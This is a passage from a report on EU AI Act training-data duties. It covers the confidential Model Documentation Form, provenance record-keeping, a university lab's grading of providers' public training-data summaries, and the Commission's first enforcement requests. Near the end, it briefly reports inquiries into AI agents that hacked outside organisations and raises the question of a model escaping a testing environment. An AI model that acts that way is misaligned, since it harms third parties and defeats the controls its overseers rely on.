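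Providers may worry more about lawsuits than about competitors. The Law Society of Ireland notes that disclosure in the EU could expose them to legal claims elsewhere. If a summary names a website, the website's owner would have useful evidence in any country, so rightsholders want precise entries and providers have a reason to prefer vague ones.

### The confidential documentation

For the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, signatories to the Code can use the *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who may see each item. These are the items on training data:

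| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of sources, such as crawling, user data or synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Scope, such as subjects, regions and languages | Yes | Yes | No |
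| Cleaning and other curation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for unsuitable sources, including unlawfully processed personal data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures against bias | Yes | Yes | No |

The form is more precise than the public summary about amounts and methods. It gives amounts to two significant figures, which distinguishes 15 trillion tokens from 16 trillion, while the public summary puts both in the top band. The provider also explains in the form how it obtained the rights to third-party data, unless the public summary already covers this. But the form has no field for domain names, and the recommended length for describing how the provider obtained and selected its data is only 300 words. A properly completed public summary would therefore name more websites than the confidential form.

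Companies that build on the model automatically receive the part of the form meant for them, and signatories should answer their further questions within 14 days. Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* says that the AI Office sees information from the form only if it requests specific items and states its legal basis and purpose. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must keep trade secrets confidential.

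Rightsholders and researchers have no access to the form. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* criticises this and calls for public reporting, which the Code only encourages signatories to consider. A bank that builds a chatbot on the model can learn from the form how the provider cleaned the data, but not how the provider obtained the rights to it. If the bank wants to check whether the training was lawful, as the EDPB recommends, it will have to ask the provider for more information.

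### The records behind both documents

A provider can complete both documents only if it keeps track of where each item came from until the end of the pipeline. The thresholds for datasets and domains depend on the data that remains after filtering, but the information about its origin is available only at the start. If extraction saves the text of a page and discards its address, the provider can still count tokens but can no longer rank domains. It would need at least these records:

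| Record | Use in the public summary | Use in the confidential form |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset name, version, link and licence | Naming large public datasets | Explaining how the provider obtained the data and the rights |
| Web address, crawler and date of collection | Listing top domains and the crawling period | Describing sources and selection |
| Robots.txt file and piracy lists, with dates | Describing opt-outs and excluded websites | Explaining how the provider selected the data |
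| Filter versions and amounts removed | Describing the removal of illegal content | Describing curation and checks for unsuitable sources |
| Amount of each type of content after filtering | Choosing size bands and applying the 3% rule | Reporting amounts to two significant figures |
| Name and version of the model that generated an item | Naming the sources of synthetic data | Describing how the provider generated the data |

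Deduplication can distort these records. Suppose the same article appears in Common Crawl and in a provider's own crawl. If the software always keeps the Common Crawl copy, the article's website makes up a smaller share of the provider's crawled data, and its domain may drop out of the top 10% even though the crawler fetched every page. The provider should therefore record the source of every copy, including those it deletes.

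The records need little storage. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens might consist of 10 billion documents with 1,000 tokens each. At 200 bytes per document, the records would take up 2 terabytes, compared with about 40 terabytes for the text itself. Reconstructing the same information after training would take far more work, and would be impossible for pages whose addresses the provider had deleted.

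Signatories must protect their documentation from unintended changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. This rule doesn't cover every log behind the documentation. Web addresses can contain people's names, so the GDPR gives providers a reason to delete detailed logs sooner and keep only the totals for each domain. But a provider that did this could no longer tell a publisher whether it had used a particular article.

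## The published summaries compared, and the first enforcement requests

The summary for GPT-6 Astra is one of 80 that researchers had found by early December 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades these summaries. Small open projects mostly receive As and Bs, while the largest commercial developers receive Cs and Ds. The European Commission sent its first formal questions to providers in August 2026. By then, several of the largest developers had published something.

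### How the assessment works

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains the method, which breaks the Commission's template into 242 questions, each assigned to one of six dimensions of quality. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness determine the transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension determine the usefulness grade, which reflects whether people such as rightsholders can find the information, understand it and act on it.

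An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if missing or inadequate. The score is then multiplied by a weight for the question's importance. For example, the date on which the model reached the EU market has a weight of 1, while each question about the list of crawled domains has a weight of 25. A provider that links to a public dataset without saying which version it used earns all 20 points for the link, which count towards usefulness, but none of the 20 points for the version, which count towards transparency.

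The team converts the points into percentages and then into letter grades from A+ to F. It leaves out questions that do not apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data loses no points for skipping the follow-up fields.

### The five documents of January 2026

In January 2026, the team looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. It did find four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a public summary:

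| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI, which trains on licensed data | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Apertus scored highest because its developers followed the template closely, filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply. It received full marks for transparency in six of the eight parts of the assessment. Most of the points it lost were in the general part, where some fields contained irrelevant information.

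Microsoft's document for Phi-4 left out whole parts of the template, including the one on user data. Microsoft answered a question about data sources by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document scored 4% for transparency about public datasets and 0% for crawled data. However, Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so the company has until August 2027 to publish a summary under the Act's transition period.

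The other developers made mistakes they could easily correct. Hugging Face used the wrong field to list the models that had generated SmolLM3's synthetic data, and it published the summary as an interactive web page that readers cannot easily save. SpeakLeash referred readers to scientific papers for details of Bielik's datasets instead of including those details in the summary.

The researchers offered to discuss the results with the four smaller developers, but when they wrote their article, only the Apertus team had replied. The team accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. The Apertus 1.5 summary nevertheless received a B+ for transparency, down from the first version's A. Google and OpenAI told journalists in January that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not respond.

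### From five summaries to 80

The number of known summaries rose quickly during 2026, but so did the number of models for which the team could not find one:

| Date | Summaries found | Graded | Judged missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | 5 | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 38 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 64 | 46 |

If every summary covered one model, the team would have found about 66% of the required summaries in August and 63% in December. Publication may therefore have barely kept up with new models, although the team also became stricter about which models need their own summary.

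The list of missing summaries is preliminary. In December, the AI Accountability Lab listed 14 models from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Some of these may be versions that can share another model's summary.

The list probably also omits models that do need a summary. It contains no Chinese models, although AIAL noted in August that Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi had recently released some. At that time, AIAL had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

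### Open projects and large developers

These are the December grades for the main developers:

| Developer | Models graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad (one summary) | A+ | A+ |
| Pleias | Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI | Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | Six models, including GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
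| Mistral | Five models, including Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok Voice Think Fast | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Seven other summaries, including one for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark, Muse Image, Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Anyone can download the parameters of DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4, but their summaries scored far below those of Pleias and Swiss AI, which also publish most of their training data or the means to reconstruct it. Releasing parameters is therefore not enough to produce a good summary. Developers that have already documented their datasets publicly only need to copy the details into the template.

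Commercial companies can also do well. Bria received a B+ and an A+ in December. For its model Kolibri-1, the German company Aleph Alpha received an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

The top grade is a poor guide to what large developers could achieve. Pleias trained Baguettotron on a single synthetic dataset, using about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute at which a model presumably falls under the Act. Pleias probably had no duty to publish a summary and had little to document. Apertus is a fairer comparison, because its developers documented a far larger corpus from many sources and still received an A and an A+.

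Signing the Code of Practice made no visible difference either. Most of the summaries from Anthropic, a signatory, received the same grades as those from Meta, which did not sign.

### Gaps that recur

In its August review, AIAL concluded that most providers were trying to tick boxes instead of meeting their obligations. It found the following problems repeatedly:

| Gap | Example | Consequence |
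|---|---|---|
| Hard to find | OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act | Rightsholders may not know that a summary exists |
| Unclear which models it covers | Google published one document for a whole family of models | Readers cannot tell which data went into which model |
| No crawled domains | No provider named them | Website owners cannot tell whether a provider used their pages |
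| No dataset version | Most providers named Common Crawl without a version | Nobody can look up which pages the dataset contained |
| No crawler name | Mistral left it out | Website owners do not know which crawler to block |
| Vague wording | Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure against illegal content | Readers cannot tell whether it did |
| Little about people's rights | Few providers explained how they keep up with requests from users | People cannot tell what happens after they object |

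The missing domains matter in current disputes. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude. Readers should be able to check in Anthropic's summary whether Reddit was among its main sources, but the summary names no crawled websites.

Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and AIAL found that these summaries often differ in important ways. Google's shared documents may therefore hide similar differences between its models.

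The AI Office could solve the first problem itself. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a central website that hosts every summary and gives providers an online form. The form could also reject entries that name a dataset without a version.

### Weaknesses of the grading method

The assessment treats the template's optional fields as mandatory, because the team wants to reward providers that volunteer more information. A provider could therefore lose points even if it meets every legal requirement. In the part on crawled data, the questions about the optional comments field have a combined weight of 100, the same as the questions about the mandatory list of domains. One of them is whether the provider names more domains than it has to.

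Providers with fewer kinds of data also have less to explain. Bria used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information, and received full marks for transparency in every part on data sources. Apertus and SmolLM3 received full marks for transparency about crawled data, apparently because their developers relied on other people's crawls and could answer that they had used no crawlers. OpenAI runs its own crawler, so up to 46 questions apply to it in that part. This difference probably explains some of the gap between open projects and large developers, but it does not excuse a company for omitting the domains it crawled.

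Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that they did not test the method with providers, rightsholders or regulators. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result. They recorded no disagreements, but two people scoring separately would have given better evidence that others would reach the same grades.

The overall percentages are also difficult to reproduce. According to the article, they are averages of the percentages for each part, but a plain average of the published usefulness figures gives 70% for SmolLM3 and 83% for Bielik, while the article reports 86% and 71%. The team may have given some parts more weight than others. Since a plain average would reverse the order of these two models, a difference of one letter grade between two summaries means little.

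Outsiders also cannot check whether most entries are true. One question is whether the provider left out any large public dataset that it used. The evaluators could check this for Apertus, whose developers published their data pipeline, but for GPT-6 Astra only OpenAI knows. The grades therefore mainly measure how well a company completed the document.

A summary with a mediocre grade may still comply with the law. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that all the January documents except Phi-4's clearly met the Act's standard, including Bielik's, which got a C+ for usefulness. It is unclear how much lower a summary could score and still comply.

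The wide gap between Apertus and the large developers is informative despite these weaknesses, because much of it comes from missing information that the template explicitly requires, such as dataset versions and domain names. Changing the weights would not supply that information.

### The decisions behind the data

Summaries with better grades might still not tell the public what it most needs to know. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of a dataset's contents reveals little about why its developers chose them or how anyone could challenge the choice.

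Orr gives web crawling as one example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, but outsiders do not know how these find and prioritise new pages. Orr cites research suggesting that such methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language websites run by institutions. Two companies could name the same top domains and still have collected very different pages from them.

Orr also objects that developers write their documentation afterwards and present improvised decisions as an orderly process, so readers cannot see that other choices were possible. He finds the same vagueness in OpenAI's disclosure under a similar California law, which took effect in January 2026. xAI is challenging that law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets.

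His argument is strongest for researchers who study bias. A photographer who wants to know whether a company copied her pictures needs the list of sources more than the reasons for choosing them. But some technical decisions affect rightsholders directly. EngGPT 2's copyright filter, for example, could remove three times as much text depending on the threshold. A summary that mentioned only "copyright filtering" would leave out the threshold, which determined whether a particular article stayed in.

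The Trinity method gives providers little incentive to explain such choices. Providers earn points for describing how they selected part of a public dataset. But in the field on types of content, they lose points for explaining why they included them, because the template does not call for reasons there. A provider that followed Orr's advice in that field would get a lower grade for clarity.

### The first formal requests

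The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. Separately, it required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

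Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. The 46 models on the AI Accountability Lab's December list come from only 13 companies, so the Commission must have contacted some companies that are not on the list. Some of these may have published a summary but not answered the informal questions, and others may be developers that the lab has not examined.

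Companies must answer a formal request from the Commission. If a company does not, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order the provider to take specific measures. It fines companies for breaking the underlying rules only as a last resort.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the office now expects providers to have already checked whether their models fall under the Act, written the documentation, appointed a representative if they need one, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

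### Complaints and staffing

The AI Office has also opened three channels for reports from outside, which it treats as confidential. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes who can use them:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
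| Whistleblower tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible violations of the Act |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Alleged infringements by the model's provider |

None of these channels clearly suits a newspaper that wants to report a missing or vague summary. The general complaint tool covers AI systems such as chatbots, but the duty to publish a summary applies to the underlying model. The newspaper could try the tool if the same company provides both the system and the model, or write to the contact point that signatories of the Code must offer. An employee who knows that a summary is false has a more suitable channel.

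The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A few people may be enough to check whether summaries are complete, since a small university team has graded 64 of them. Checking whether they are accurate would take much longer, because officials would have to compare the entries with a provider's internal records. The unit may have little time for training data because it also works on the risks of the most advanced models.

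### Inquiries since October

The AI Accountability Lab, citing press reports, says the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply with the duty to publish summaries. No formal proceedings or fines over training data had become public by 6 December 2026.

In October, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules, because it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. That question hardly affects the duties on training data, which apply once a provider places a model on the market.

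The Commission sent the two companies further questions in November, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from several civil society organisations. They want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removing models from the market, and to develop the ability to verify providers' reports about themselves. The letter is about safety, but the same ability would help the Commission check training-data summaries.

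Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

### Did enforcement lead companies to publish?

The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement helped prompt developers to publish. In December 2025, four months after the duty to publish summaries began, Open Future found only short passages about training data from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. It suspected that each company was waiting for another to publish first while the Commission could not yet impose fines, and suggested that they did not want to admit how similar their data was. In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues still found no summaries from the leading developers. By 7 August, five days after the enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic,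 Mistral and xAI had published theirs.

The AI Office sent the formal requests 17 days after those publications, so the requests cannot have caused them. The approaching deadline, the Commission's informal questions and the time companies needed to interpret a new template are all plausible causes. More than one may have contributed, and the dates alone are not enough to determine which did.

The Trinity team found 34 more documents between January and early August, about five a month, and another 41 in the following four months, about ten a month. The requests could have caused this increase, but 12 of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade in December are Microsoft's, and most of these cover models released before August 2025, whose summaries are not due until August 2027. Other new summaries accompany models that came out only in the autumn. The counts also depend on when the researchers found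 each document, which may be long after the company published it.

A better test would compare companies that received a request with similar companies that did not. The Commission would have to name the recipients, and the researchers would need the publication date of each summary.

There is less sign that enforcement has improved the summaries. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra nine days after the first requests, but that summary received the same grades as its summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was already online on 7 August. The requests may have put little pressure on companies like OpenAI to add detail, because the Commission said it chose recipients because of missing summaries and unanswered questions, not vague entries.
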